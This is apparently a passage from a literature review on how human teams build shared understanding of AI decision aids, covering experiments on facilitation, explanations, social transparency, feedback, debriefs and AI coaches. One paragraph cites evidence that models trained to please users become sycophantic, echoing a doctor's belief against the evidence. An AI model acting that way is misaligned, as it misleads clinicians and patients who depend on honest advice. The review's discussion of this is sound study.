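Córdova's task was also easier than the city choice in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment. In every Córdova group, one of the three members favoured the best candidate from the start and the other two each favoured someone else, and this kind of disagreement tends to help. In Alsobay's experiment, each member's facts pointed to the same wrong city. Córdova's participants also had an explicit counting rule, while Alsobay's had to judge how much each fact mattered. Finally, Alsobay's participants reported their group's decision instead of voting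 individually, so a facilitator had less scope to raise the success rate by persuading a last dissenter. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, as could the more adaptive facilitator.

### An AI that holds some of the facts

None of these facilitators recommended an option, but the AI did in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members*, a study by Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) from Mannheim, Darmstadt and Karlsruhe. Teams had to decide whether to believe its recommendation. The researchers asked 215 students in 81 teams to choose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and the others each had four strengths and six weaknesses. Participants had ten minutes to memorise their own part of this information, then up to 30 minutes to discuss it face to face.

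Some teams consisted of three people. Others had three people and a chatbot called Alex, built on GPT-3.5, that had all the information and recommended the right candidate. The remaining teams had two people and a version of Alex that had only the third person's information and recommended a wrong candidate. The teams knew that Alex had relevant information but didn't know how much.

| | Three people | Three people and an AI with all the facts | Two people and an AI with some of the facts |
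|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| Common facts mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Private facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Followed the AI's recommendation | | 79% | 41% |
| Chose the right candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |

Teams whose chatbot had all the facts did much better than the others. But they could have done even better by accepting its recommendation without discussion, so they may have succeeded more because its advice was good than because they understood the candidates better. The chatbot also reminded people of facts they had forgotten. Teams with a chatbot, whether or not it had all the facts, mentioned far more of the facts that every member had already read than teams without one.

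The partly informed AI more closely resembles a decision aid on the ward. Its recommendation was wrong, but its facts were correct, and the team needed some that neither person had. The best response was to reject the recommendation and use the facts. Most teams rejected the recommendation but did not make good use of the facts. They questioned the AI more than the other teams did and discussed the facts only it had at length, but they were no more accurate than teams with no AI. All eight teams that chose correctly had at least one member who had favoured the right candidate before the discussion.

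These teams therefore mostly avoided over-reliance without making better decisions. Zercher and colleagues think this happened because nobody could confirm the AI's private facts, so people came to doubt everything it told them. This explanation fits Brodbeck's model, and trust was slightly lower for this version (3.21 out of 5, against 3.47). But the two versions had different information and made different recommendations, so the experiment cannot show which difference reduced trust. Teams also varied in size, and having one fewer person to remember the facts may have affected the discussion.

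### From common facts to a common interpretation

Context improves a team's domain models only if someone mentions a fact, the others believe it, and they understand what it means for the case. Alsobay and colleagues' facilitator got members to mention more facts, but their decisions did not improve. Córdova and colleagues' facilitators led to more correct decisions, though often not everyone in the group had the evidence. None of the three experiments separately measured what each member thought the facts meant before and after the discussion, so they cannot show whether anyone's domain model improved or whether teammates' models became more similar.

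People can share a fact and still disagree about what it means. Suppose the nurse tells the doctors about the walk to the bathroom. The nurse thinks the walk explains the high heart rate, so the patient is fine. The junior doctor thinks a healthy heart would not race after such a short walk, so the patient is worse than the aid's output indicates. A researcher who counted only the facts mentioned would record the same success whether or not the two agreed.

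To judge an AI's advice, a team also has to connect the facts its members know with the AI's output. The facilitation experiments did not include this step. Participants compared cities or candidates, and the facilitators made no recommendations of their own. On the ward, if nobody knows that the aid gave great weight to one heart-rate reading, the nurse may not realize that the walk is relevant. The most useful private fact could then go unmentioned, even in a team that is willing to share information.

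This affects how designers should provide context to a team. Holstein and Satzger advise them to give decision-makers the context they need without overloading them. A chart on a shared screen gives everyone the same facts, and groups already talk too much about facts that everyone has. The chart may therefore help each person individually but make the group less likely to discuss the nurse's observation. Holstein and Satzger also mention uncertainty measures that indicate missing variables, which might suit a team better. If the aid displayed a note that it has no record of what the patient was doing before the reading, the nurse would know exactly what to add.

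No experiment here has tested this with a team. A direct test would have members discuss cases in which their private facts explain the aid's errors, and others in which similar facts are irrelevant and the aid is right. If members learned to distinguish the two kinds of case and gave similar answers when asked separately, the discussion would have improved their domain models as well as spread the facts.

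## How explanations work when a team interprets them together

An explanation could show the nurse that the aid's rating depended heavily on one heart-rate reading, which could prompt her to mention the patient's walk to the bathroom. In Holstein and Satzger's framework, explanations develop a person's information-processing model, which is their understanding of how the AI works. But teammates also discuss the explanations they read, and researchers know less about how explanations work in those discussions.

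### What an explanation changes for one reader

An AI decision aid can explain itself in several ways. The ward examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Form | Example | What a reader could learn | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Heart rate 45%, white-cell count 30% | Which facts to check | The reader may assume the same weights apply to every patient |
| Similar cases | Three past patients who got worse | What kind of patient the rating fits | The cases may match on recorded data but differ in what matters |
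| Confidence score | 80% | How often to expect an error | The reader may take it as the patient's chance of deteriorating |
| Language-model rationale | A paragraph about early infection | A story to check against the patient | It may be plausible without describing how the aid reached its rating |

Srivastava and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which cover one decision, from global ones, which describe how the model behaves overall. All four examples are local, so readers have to generalise for themselves. After seeing similar feature weights for a few patients, the nurse may decide that the aid always depends on heart rate.

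Holstein and Satzger cite Bauer and co-workers (2023) on how explanations can develop people's mental models, and Spitzer and co-workers (2024) on how incorrect explanations can distort them. Holstein and Satzger add that people filter new information through the models they already have and may resist evidence that contradicts those models. A senior doctor who thinks the aid exaggerates after surgery may therefore see the weights as proof that it does.

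People are also poor judges of which explanations help them. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which non-experts preferred visual explanations but performed better with written ones. In another, showing people how a model worked improved their tested understanding but could leave them feeling that they understood less. A later study of similar explanations in a different subject area found the opposite. This could matter in a team because the people who feel they understand an explanation are probably the ones who speak up about it.

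A bare confidence score gives people little to reason with. The review *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes a study in which participants gave their lowest ranking to an explanation that gave only a confidence level. In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) interviewed a senior salesperson who complained that a pricing tool provided a confidence level and "gibberish that the engineers will understand." The salesperson could use the tool only because other sellers had supplied the background.

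### What happens to an explanation in a team

Suppose the aid gives a confidence of 80% and lists the white-cell count and heart rate as its two main factors. The junior doctor knows that the patient takes a steroid that raises the white-cell count, and the nurse knows about the walk. Together they could show that neither factor is good evidence of deterioration.

When more people read the explanation, somebody is more likely to notice a problem. If each of the three colleagues has a 30% chance of seeing that it doesn't fit the patient, and they read it independently, there is a 66% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.7³). But if the explanation is misleading, all three may start with the same mistaken idea. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps, which might reduce this danger. A team could give each explanation in a pair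 to a different member, but then neither could check what the other had read.

Often one person reads the screen and reports to the others. When the junior doctor relays the explanation by phone, they can add, "But that's the steroid," which the aid may not have taken into account. They can also mix in a guess. If the senior doctor hears that "it's picking up an infection", they can't tell whether the infection was in the aid's explanation or the junior doctor added it, and may mistake the guess for the aid's output.

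People also reword what they relay. This can help, since Srivastava and colleagues point out that an explanation has to be at a level of abstraction that makes sense to the individual, and a colleague may know what that level is. But if a colleague relays the aid's confidence score as "pretty sure", that could mean 60% or 90%. If the scores are accurate, the aid is wrong in four out of ten cases at 60% and in one out of ten at 90%, and a team that hears only "pretty sure" will treat these cases alike. Some of the aid's terms may remain after the rewording, since teams can adopt an AI's vocabulary even when they distrust it.

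Even when the wording reaches everyone unchanged, the nurse and the junior doctor may interpret a high heart rate differently. If they notice this and take the pulse again, the result can show which interpretation is right, and both learn something about the aid. Otherwise, the team may accept the first interpretation someone offers, whether or not it is right.

Miller (2017) argued in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers should study how people explain things to each other, including the social expectations involved. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Miller gives two reasons why people ask for explanations: to find meaning, usually when something conflicts with what they believe, and to manage social interaction, for example by changing somebody's beliefs or actions.

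A team that asks why the white-cell count mattered so much is looking for meaning, and may discover the steroid. But it may also keep looking until it finds a satisfying but false answer. Somebody who says, "Even the computer thinks it's an infection," is arguing for a side. Arguing can improve accuracy if it prompts the others to produce the blood results. But if three people cite the same explanation, the team may mistake one piece of evidence for three. Groups in Chiang's experiment already followed the AI more often than individuals did, even without explanations to cite.

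A language model can make it easier to argue one side, because people can ask it for supporting arguments. *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* (Jain, 2025) cites evidence that training models to please users can produce sycophancy, in which a model's answers match the user's beliefs even when those beliefs conflict with the evidence. A doctor who asks, "Could this be an infection?" may get a paragraph in favour of infection and read it to the team as if it were an independent opinion.

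### The same explanations for groups and individuals

Schmude and colleagues gave the same explanations to 12 people working alone and to 8 focus groups of three to five people. The explanations described an algorithm designed to predict Austrian job-seekers' chances of finding work. The public employment agency never put the algorithm into live use. Participants could choose from 36 questions and answers about the system's data, workings, use and context. They completed four tasks and decided whether the agency should deploy the system.

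The explanations helped groups create a shared understanding and find arguments for and against deployment. People working alone studied the explanations in more depth and performed better on the tasks, but missed having others to talk to. This fits the concern that each member of a group may read less carefully. But the study had only 20 sessions, too few to estimate the difference precisely. Participants were also deciding whether to adopt a system, not whether to follow its advice about one patient.

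Everyone in the study had the same explanations, so it also can't show whether groups need different explanations from individuals. Naiseh, Webb and colleagues argue in *XAI for Group-AI Interaction* that they do. Testing this would take at least four conditions, with individuals and groups each working with and without an explanation. If the explanation raised individuals' accuracy in predicting the AI's errors by 10 percentage points and groups' by only 4, working in a group would have reduced its benefit by 6 points. None of the studies described here made this comparison, so the effects of relaying, rewording and arguing over explanations are inferred from research on individuals and on conversation.

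### Seeing what colleagues did with the advice

An explanation of the algorithm leaves out how colleagues have used it. Ehsan and colleagues propose adding this information, which they call social transparency. For each past recommendation, users would see who followed or overrode it, what happened, when, and why. If a senior doctor overrode two alerts because intensive care was full, a comment saying so would keep colleagues from concluding that the doctor distrusted the system.

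The researchers interviewed 29 people who used or worked on AI systems, mostly in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare. Each participant imagined selling software to a client. An AI recommended a price of $100 and listed the factors behind it. The participant named a price and rated their confidence in it. They then saw how often teammates had sold at the recommended price, followed by records of three colleagues' decisions. One of these colleagues was a director who had sold below cost to keep a customer.

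| | Before seeing colleagues' decisions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean price | $110.70 | $73.80 |
| Standard deviation of prices | $57.20 | $15.80 |
| Mean confidence (out of 10) | 6.4 | 8.3 |

After seeing the records, 26 of the 29 participants lowered their price and 24 became more confident. Their prices also moved much closer together, as measured by standard deviation. But the client was imaginary, so there was no correct price, and the study can't show whether people converged on a better answer or just imitated the same three colleagues. It also had no comparison group. Ehsan and colleagues say readers should treat the findings as formative rather than evaluative.

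The interviews suggest how such records could affect a team's model of an AI. Some participants trusted the AI less after seeing its failures but trusted their own decisions more. Others said they would trust an AI more if trusted colleagues used it. One security analyst said "people are black boxes too, you know," and liked having explanations from both the AI and people.

Participants worried about groupthink, deference to senior colleagues, loss of privacy and having too much to read. They also doubted that busy people would write useful comments. Another problem is that the records may describe an earlier version of the AI.

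A short list of past cases can also be unrepresentative. If an aid is right 80% of the time and the display shows three randomly chosen past cases, there is about a 10% chance that the aid was wrong in at least two of them (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). Team members who all saw those three cases would then share the false impression that the aid is usually wrong.

A 2020 paper, *Human-centered Explainable AI*, had already suggested an experiment in which some people would get only technical explanations and others would also see signals from teammates, such as upvotes. It proposed measuring people's confidence in their decisions, which would not show whether the decisions were right. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) restates the case for social transparency in the era of large language models. It points out that the approach works whether or not anyone can see inside the model, but illustrates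 it with the same sales scenario.

### Users who explain the system to each other

Colleagues can also write the explanations themselves. *Collaborative Explainable AI* (Mamun, Hoffman and Mueller, 2021) describes a question-and-answer site, similar to Stack Exchange, where users post what they have learned about an AI system and comment on each other's posts. Users can file posts under topics such as "How can it fool me?" and "Here's a trick I discovered."

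*Investigating the Impact of Online Human Collaboration in Explanation of AI Systems* (Mamun, 2021) tested the site with an AI that identified tools in photographs. The researchers had photographed or altered each tool in ten ways, for example by turning it into a sketch or adding a leafy frame. A small group of users looked through the results and posted explanations. One wrote that a blue frame did not consistently impair the AI, because the AI usually misidentified a framed image only when it had also misidentified the original.

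Two raters checked 79 of the group's statements against the AI's results. Both judged 66 of them correct and only one incorrect, and at least one rater considered the other 12 partly correct. Most statements described patterns across many images, whereas algorithmic explanations often cover one case at a time. The group's statements mostly described what the AI did, and few gave a reason for it. A user who knows that the AI often gets a certain kind of image wrong can predict those errors without knowing their cause.

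In an experiment, 69 students answered ten questions about how the AI would perform on certain tools in certain conditions. Those who could read the users' explanations got 65% right, compared with 54% for those who could only browse the AI's results (*p* = .03). Both groups took about the same amount of time. The students with explanations said they had guessed on 14% of answers, compared with 5% for the other group, and guesses were right only about a quarter of the time. When they used the explanations, they got 73% right.

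Both groups had access to all the answers, so this was a favourable test. The students worked alone, and nobody compared the site with algorithmic explanations or with notes by one careful author. The experiment therefore shows that written observations from other users can help a newcomer, but not that discussion among the people who wrote them made the observations better. A live team would also have to keep its notes up to date, because a warning about blue frames could mislead everyone after an update fixed the problem.

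In *Assessing Satisfaction in and Understanding of a Collaborative Explainable AI (Cxai) System*, Mamun, Alam and colleagues (2022) report two experiments in which people with access to user-written explanations understood the system better and were more satisfied with it. These are probably the two experiments from Mamun's thesis. Mamun, Novak and Salwei have since extended the approach to healthcare, where clinicians, patients and caregivers may all need explanations.

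### A child-welfare office that worked out its own explanations

In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) studied staff at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who had learned about an AI mostly from using it and from each other. The staff use this AI, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help decide which reports to investigate. The tool produces a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The researchers observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors, spending about 37.5 hours at the office.

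The county had published documents about the tool online, but it deliberately told its workers little about the model. The designers and administrators feared that workers would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. After about five years of use, most workers knew very little about how the model worked. They saw only a number or a message that they must screen the case in or out.

So the workers experimented. They bet on what the next score would be, then checked. They discussed surprising scores across the open office, although officially each case belonged to one screener and one supervisor. They also calculated a score without a certain family member, then again with that person included.

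These methods often produced accurate predictions. Because the county had published details of the model, the researchers could also compare some of the workers' common beliefs with the features the model used.

| Belief | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Repeated referrals raise the score | As workers believed |
| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | Largely as workers believed |
| More people in the report means a higher score | True for parents, alleged perpetrators and victims; more children lowered the score |
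| Use of welfare benefits raises the score | The model stopped using welfare records in November 2018 |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some workers only) | The model has included broad types of allegation since 2018 |

Workers may have misjudged the effect of family size because they added people to the report one at a time. In one case, adding a father led to an automatic screen-in. A screener explained that he had children with other people who had a long history with the agency. Workers could easily conclude from such cases that more people mean a higher score. To separate the effect of family size from the effect of past contact with the agency, they would have had to add someone with no such links, which is difficult with real families.

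The betting game let workers test how well they predicted the score, but not whether the score was right about the child. A worker could become very good at the game without learning when to override the tool.

Workers' beliefs about the model could also affect what they entered. One worker, who thought the type of allegation mattered, avoided going "super crazy on allegations" so as not to raise the score unfairly. Keeping the model's workings secret therefore did not stop workers from adjusting their inputs.

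This is some of the best evidence of how colleagues come to understand an AI at work, but Kawakami and colleagues did not measure how similar the workers' mental models were. They also couldn't trace where each belief came from, so workers may have formed some beliefs separately by seeing the same kinds of cases. The discussions later became less frequent. Workers who reported problems with scores often got replies defending the tool, and they said they now criticised it less with colleagues.

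Workers could correct some of the tool's errors without understanding it fully. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022), which summarises a companion study, reports that workers' decisions reduced racial disparities in the tool's recommendations. One worker dismissed a ten-year-old prison record as irrelevant to the present. That judgement required knowledge of the family's situation, not of the model's weights. In a follow-up, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) used interface design concepts to explore the difficulties of making these decisions with AI.

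### An AI that revises its explanation with people

The child-welfare workers could discuss a score with each other but could not question the tool about it. Jain proposes an AI that builds, criticises and revises a causal explanation together with an expert. In Jain's example, an AI assistant notices that a student draws correct diagrams of Newton's third law but explains it wrongly in words. It suggests to the teacher that the problem may be language. The teacher and the assistant test this idea, and both revise their view of the student.

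Jain sketches how to train such an assistant by giving it a score to maximise:

*J* ≈ E[Σ γᵗ*rₜ*] − λ_W E[*d_W*] − λ_G E[*d_G*]

E is the expected value. The first term adds up *rₜ*, which measures how well the joint task goes at each time *t*, with γ reducing the weight of later results. The distance *d_W* measures how much the assistant's causal model differs from the expert's, and *d_G* does the same for their goals. The two λ values set how much these differences count against the assistant.

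The formula has the same weakness as measuring how similar a team's mental models are without measuring how accurate they are. If the teacher is wrong about the student, the assistant can reduce *d_W* to zero either by correcting the teacher or by adopting the mistake. Only the results of the task would show which it had done, and they may come too late. Jain recognises the danger and wants the assistant to present counter-evidence when it has good reason to disagree. The proposal is a research agenda, and Jain has not tested it in an experiment.

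It also focuses on one expert, while a team may have several causal models. The nurse thinks the walk raised the patient's heart rate, and the junior doctor thinks an infection did. An assistant that moves closer to one of these models may move away from the other. Jain suggests rewarding disagreements that lead to a test neither side would have run alone. On the ward, the assistant could suggest taking the pulse again after the patient rests, because the nurse's explanation predicts it will fall and the junior doctor's predicts it will stay high.

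## How feedback corrects a team's model of an AI over time

If the nurse and the junior doctor take the pulse again, they learn about one patient. To learn when the aid fails, they need results from many patients and the source of each wrong decision. Holstein and Satzger expect performance feedback to show a person where they are better or worse than the AI. A team has more possible sources of error to consider, because a wrong decision can start with the AI, with one member or in the discussion.

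### Tracing a wrong decision

The three colleagues could tell these errors apart by each writing down a judgement before they discuss a case. The table gives four cases where they later learned the right answer.

| Case | Aid | Nurse | Junior doctor | Senior doctor | Team | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | The aid erred, and two members gave up a correct answer |
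| 2 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | The junior doctor erred, and the others corrected the mistake |
| 3 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The aid erred, and nobody knew better |
| 4 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | The senior doctor erred, and the others gave way |

In all four cases the team went along with the senior doctor, who was right only once. The aid was right twice, and a simple vote on the members' private judgements would have got three cases right. A team that received only its score of one in four would not see this, and its members might blame the aid or decide to discuss cases for longer. Four cases are too few to judge anybody by, but a longer record of this kind would show the team what to change.

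If members write down their private judgements before seeing the aid's advice, they can't tell whether the advice or the discussion changed their minds in case 1. A second private judgement, after the advice but before anyone speaks, would let them tell.

Even a long series of team scores may not show whether a team relies on the aid too much or too little. Suppose the day team and the night team each get 14 of 20 decisions right, using an aid that is right in 16 of the 20. The day team followed all four wrong recommendations and rejected two correct ones. The night team rejected all four wrong recommendations, but also six correct ones. Both teams scored 70%, but the day team's main problem is over-reliance and the night team's only problem is under-reliance. If a manager told both teams to question the aid more, the night team would probably get worse.

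| Type of feedback | What members see | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Each member's own record | Whether the AI or a colleague would have done better |
| Team-level | The record of the team's final decisions | Whether an error came from the AI, a member or the discussion |
| Comparative | The records of the AI, each member and the team on the same cases | Whether a small difference is luck |

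Without a comparison, members have to guess how much the AI contributed to a success. In Chiang's experiment, groups gave the AI more credit, relative to an equal share, than people working alone did. *Teaming in the AI Era* (Almutairi, 2025) also distinguishes between feedback received before, during and after a task. Staff on a hospital ward can only partly control this timing, since they may not know for days whether a patient was really deteriorating.

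### Pooling cases

Suppose the aid is wrong in 20% of cases, and the nurse checks 20 of its ratings against what happened to the patients. The error rate she finds has a standard error (its typical distance from the true rate) of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 20) = 0.089. She will usually find between one and seven errors, which would put her estimate between 5% and 35%.

Her colleagues can improve the estimate if they have seen other cases.

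| What the three colleagues checked | Different cases | Standard error of the pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cases each, all different | 60 | 0.052 |
| 20 cases each, of which all three saw the same 10 | 40 | 0.063 |
| The same 20 cases | 20 | 0.089 |

If the nurse and her two colleagues all saw the same 20 cases, pooling their observations improves her estimate of the error rate only if a colleague catches an outcome she misread. Pooling may still make all three more confident, because each hears the other two report the same error rate.

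How they pool their results also matters when their cases partly overlap. If the three average their percentages, the ten cases they all saw count three times, and the standard error is 0.073. They would do better to combine their lists of cases and remove the duplicates, which lowers the standard error to 0.063.

Pooling is even more useful for finding where the aid fails. Suppose a quarter of the patients have had surgery, and the aid is wrong on 40% of them but on only about 13% of the others. The nurse's 20 cases would include about five surgical patients, giving a standard error of 0.22 for that group, so she could hardly tell 40% from 13%. With 60 different cases, about 15 would be surgical and the standard error would fall to 0.13. The team could then begin to see the difference, though it would need more cases to be confident.

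### When the team sees only some outcomes

A larger sample doesn't help if the aid's errors are more likely to be left out of it. Suppose the aid also recommends scans for blood clots, and 20% of its recommendations are wrong because the patient has no clot. Staff who accept a recommendation learn from the scan whether there was a clot, but those who reject it may never find out. They can spot some bad advice, so they accept 90% of the correct recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones.

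| Out of 100 recommendations | Accepted (outcome known) | Rejected (outcome unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72 | 8 |
| Wrong | 8 | 12 |

Staff see eight errors in 80 scans and conclude that the aid errs 10% of the time, half the true rate. With more cases, they will only become surer of the wrong figure. In general, if *e* is the true error rate and staff accept a share *a* of correct advice and a share *b* of wrong advice, the error rate they see is:

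*eb* / [*eb* + (1 − *e*)*a*]

This equals *e* only when *a* and *b* are the same, which means staff can't tell good advice from bad. The better people are at catching the aid's errors, the better its record looks to them. A junior doctor who accepted everything would see the true error rate of 20%, while a more discerning colleague would see 10%. They could keep disagreeing about the aid even though both had counted correctly.

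The staff also learn nothing about their own rejections. They were right to refuse 12 scans, but they missed eight clots. They could follow up a random sample of rejected recommendations. If they checked five of the 20 and found that three of those patients had no clot, they could count each of the five as four patients and estimate that 12 of the rejected recommendations were wrong. Adding the eight wrong ones they already knew about would give the true total of 20. Scanning people who may not need it has drawbacks, so a hospital might instead check whether those patients later came back with a clot, though this would miss some clots.

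If an AI aid recommends moving a patient to intensive care and the patient stays well after the move, the staff can't tell whether the recommendation was wrong or the extra care prevented a deterioration. They might record a false alarm even though the recommendation was correct.

### Evidence on team debriefs

A record of outcomes changes a team's shared model only if members look at it and draw similar conclusions. The most studied way to do this is the debrief, or after-action review, which the US Army has used for decades. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, define a debrief by four features: participants work things out for themselves instead of being told, they aim to learn rather than judge, they discuss specific events, and they use more than one source of information. They argue that people who fear punishment become defensive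 and share less, which is a reason not to use comparative feedback about an AI for staff appraisals.

Their meta-analysis combined 46 samples. The effect size *d* is the difference between people with and without debriefs, measured in standard deviations.

| What the studies covered | Samples | *d* | *d* without three outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All debriefs | 46 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Individual debriefs | 23 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
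| Team debriefs aimed at improving the team | 16 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Of these, studies that measured team performance | 10 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Of these, studies that measured individual performance | 6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

An effect of 0.67 means the average team with debriefs does better than about 75% of teams without them. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as a 25% improvement, but the figure appears to be the rise from the 50th to the 75th percentile, not a 25% higher score. The debriefs lasted only 18 minutes on average.

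Tannenbaum and Cerasoli conclude that debriefs work best when they focus on the team and the results are also measured for the team. The effect in that case was 1.20, compared with 0.41, but the support is weaker than it appears because most of the difference disappears without the outliers. One outlier, with an effect of 3.81, was a 2008 study by Smith-Jentsch and colleagues that also looked at team mental models. Many of the studies did not assign people to debriefs at random, and those that relied on ratings found larger effects (1.07) than those that used objective measures (0.58).

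A larger meta-analysis, Keiser and Arthur's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021), found a similar benefit. Across 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, the overall effect was 0.79, though this covers several kinds of training outcome as well as performance. Matching the review to the team or the individual consistently helped, as did an objective record of what happened.

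The two analyses disagree about who should lead a debrief. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect of 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without, but only two samples had no facilitator. Keiser and Arthur found that teams did best when they led the review themselves, and that people did best when they had an objective record to work from. Their later result is based on more studies. Self-led reviews also make sense for a team that uses an AI, because the system can log every recommendation, so members depend less on an outsider to correct their memories.

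Participants in an after-action review commonly discuss what they expected, what happened, what went well and why, and what they could improve, according to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary from a US centre on the child-welfare workforce. A ward team could ask the same questions about the aid. When a surgical patient gets a high rating but stays well, each colleague would first write down the rating they had expected. The team would then check the log for the actual rating and the time of the heart-rate reading, and the nurse could say whether the patient had been walking.

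Neither meta-analysis shows that this would give a team a more accurate model of an AI. The studies measured performance and other training outcomes, and Tannenbaum and Cerasoli list the effect on shared mental models as a question for future research. QIC-WD notes that most of the rigorous studies took place in training, where an instructor usually knows what should have happened. Staff on a ward have to wait for outcomes and, as with the blood clots, will never learn some of them.

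### AI systems that coach teams

Other researchers have built AI systems that give teams feedback during their work or soon afterwards. *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests a coach that applies the earlier idea of inferring misaligned mental models from people's actions. The coach watches a team, estimates what each member intends to do next, and interrupts if their plans conflict badly enough to matter.

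Participants worked on two computer tasks with a robot teammate. In Movers, the pair had to carry three boxes to a truck, and each box took both of them to carry. In Flood, a police car and a fire truck had 30 time steps to rescue seven people at three sites, and could reach one site only by repairing a bridge together. The teammates could see only part of the scene and could not communicate, so a person might walk to one box while the robot went to another.

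Seo and colleagues first recorded 40 people doing the tasks and reporting where they meant to go, and used these records to train a model of how people behave. During a task, the coach compares the expected score if the team continues as it is, *g*(*x̂*), with the expected score under the best shared plan, *g*(*x\**). It interrupts when:

*g*(*x\**) − *g*(*x̂*) > *c* + *δ*

Here *c* is the cost of interrupting and *δ* is a safety margin. In Movers, the coach intervened only when the expected saving was more than six time steps. It then paused the task and recommended a plan, which the person could ignore.

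In a randomised trial, 30 people had the coach and 30 did not. Each did three scored rounds of both tasks.

| Task | With the coach | Without the coach | Average number of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movers (150 minus the time steps taken) | 90.8 | 78.6 | 3.9 |
| Flood (people rescued, out of seven) | 6.1 | 5.3 | 2.3 |

Seo and colleagues report both differences as significant (*p* < .001 and *p* < .01), but their analysis appears to count each person's three rounds as separate observations. Counting each person once, with 30 people per group and the same averages and standard deviations, would give *p*-values of about .007 and .06, so the evidence is stronger for Movers than for Flood.

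Each "team" had one person in it, so the trial can't show whether the coach would bring two people's mental models closer together. It also can't show that participants learned anything, because they could improve their scores just by following the recommendations, and nobody tested them afterwards without the coach. The coach also relies on a measure of a good outcome, which it has when it works out the best plan for moving boxes. If a coach on the ward detected that the nurse and the doctor were acting on different beliefs about the aid, it would have no such way to tell who was right.

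tAIfa gives feedback on how people talk to each other. Almutairi, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *tAIfa*, randomly assigned 54 people to 18 teams of three, of which ten received its feedback and eight did not. In three ten-minute rounds, the teams discussed by text chat how to rank items by their usefulness for survival, for example on a desert island. After each round, every team saw its score and an expert ranking. In the ten teams with feedback, a language model also sent each member a private message about their contribution and posted a message about the team for everyone to read. The messages drew on seven measures, including how evenly members participated and how well they used each other's expertise.

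| Third round | With tAIfa | Without tAIfa | Reported as significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of discussion | 8.8 minutes | 6.5 minutes | Yes |
| Turns per member | 7.1 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Words per team | 275 | 218 | No |
| Score | 56.7% | 45.8% | No |
| Cohesion (out of 5) | 4.16 | 4.23 | No |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.57 | No |

The feedback may have made people talk more, but there is no reliable evidence that it improved their rankings or relationships. Even the result for length is doubtful, because Almutairi and colleagues tested it as if they had more than 50 independent observations, although all three members of a team share one discussion. With 18 teams, the same figures give a *p*-value of about .10. Participants with tAIfa also reported putting in more effort across the three rounds, and one estimated that about a fifth of the information tAIfa gave was inaccurate.

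Almutairi and colleagues think the feedback may have failed to improve performance because the messages were about communication and did not say how to rank the items better. Advice to involve a quiet teammate doesn't help much if nobody knows whether a mirror is more useful than a knife. Feedback on a team's use of an AI could fail for the same reason. The night team might hold longer and more balanced discussions and still reject six correct recommendations.

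The teams without tAIfa also show that a score may do little to help a team improve. They saw their results and the expert ranking after every round, yet scored 40%, 48% and 46%. The items changed each round, so a team could use what it had learned only if it had worked out a general rule.

### When the AI changes

Feedback describes the AI that produced the past cases. If the developer updates it, a team's accurate model can become wrong overnight.

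Suppose that out of 100 patients, 20 have had surgery, and the aid is wrong about all of them and right about everyone else. The staff have learned this, so they follow the aid for the other 80 patients and judge the surgical patients themselves. They get 18 of those 20 right, for a total of 98 correct decisions. An update then fixes the problem with surgical patients but makes the aid wrong about ten of the others, which raises its accuracy from 80% to 90%. If the staff go on as before, they will get 70 of the 80 right, plus the same 18, for a total of 88. The update will have lowered the team's accuracy from 98% to 88%, which is below the 90% they would get by following the new version for every patient.

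Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who ran the factory experiment on error boundaries, also studied updates in 2019. They found that an update could raise an AI's accuracy and still hurt the performance of people who had learned to work with the previous version. They proposed measuring an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example, this is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. Developers can train a new version to avoid new errors, but may have to accept lower accuracy.

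A team's old records can delay its response to a change in the AI. If members have 60 old cases with a 20% error rate and then see eight errors in the first 20 cases after an update, the combined error rate is only 25%, even though the new version's rate is 40%. Members would notice the change sooner if the log showed which version made each recommendation.

Some AI systems also change in response to their users. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that Google researchers placed in more than 20 teams at a large technology company for five months. The agent read team chats and documents, answered questions, filed bug reports and sometimes acted without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 of the teams.

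These users had no common mental model of the agent. Some treated it as a tool, while one team named it and spoke of its "soul". It was very good at some things and very bad at others, which people rarely see in a colleague, so users who saw it do one job well could predict little about how it would do the next. One participant stopped paying attention to it early on, after learning not to trust it, and so missed most chances to find out when it was useful.

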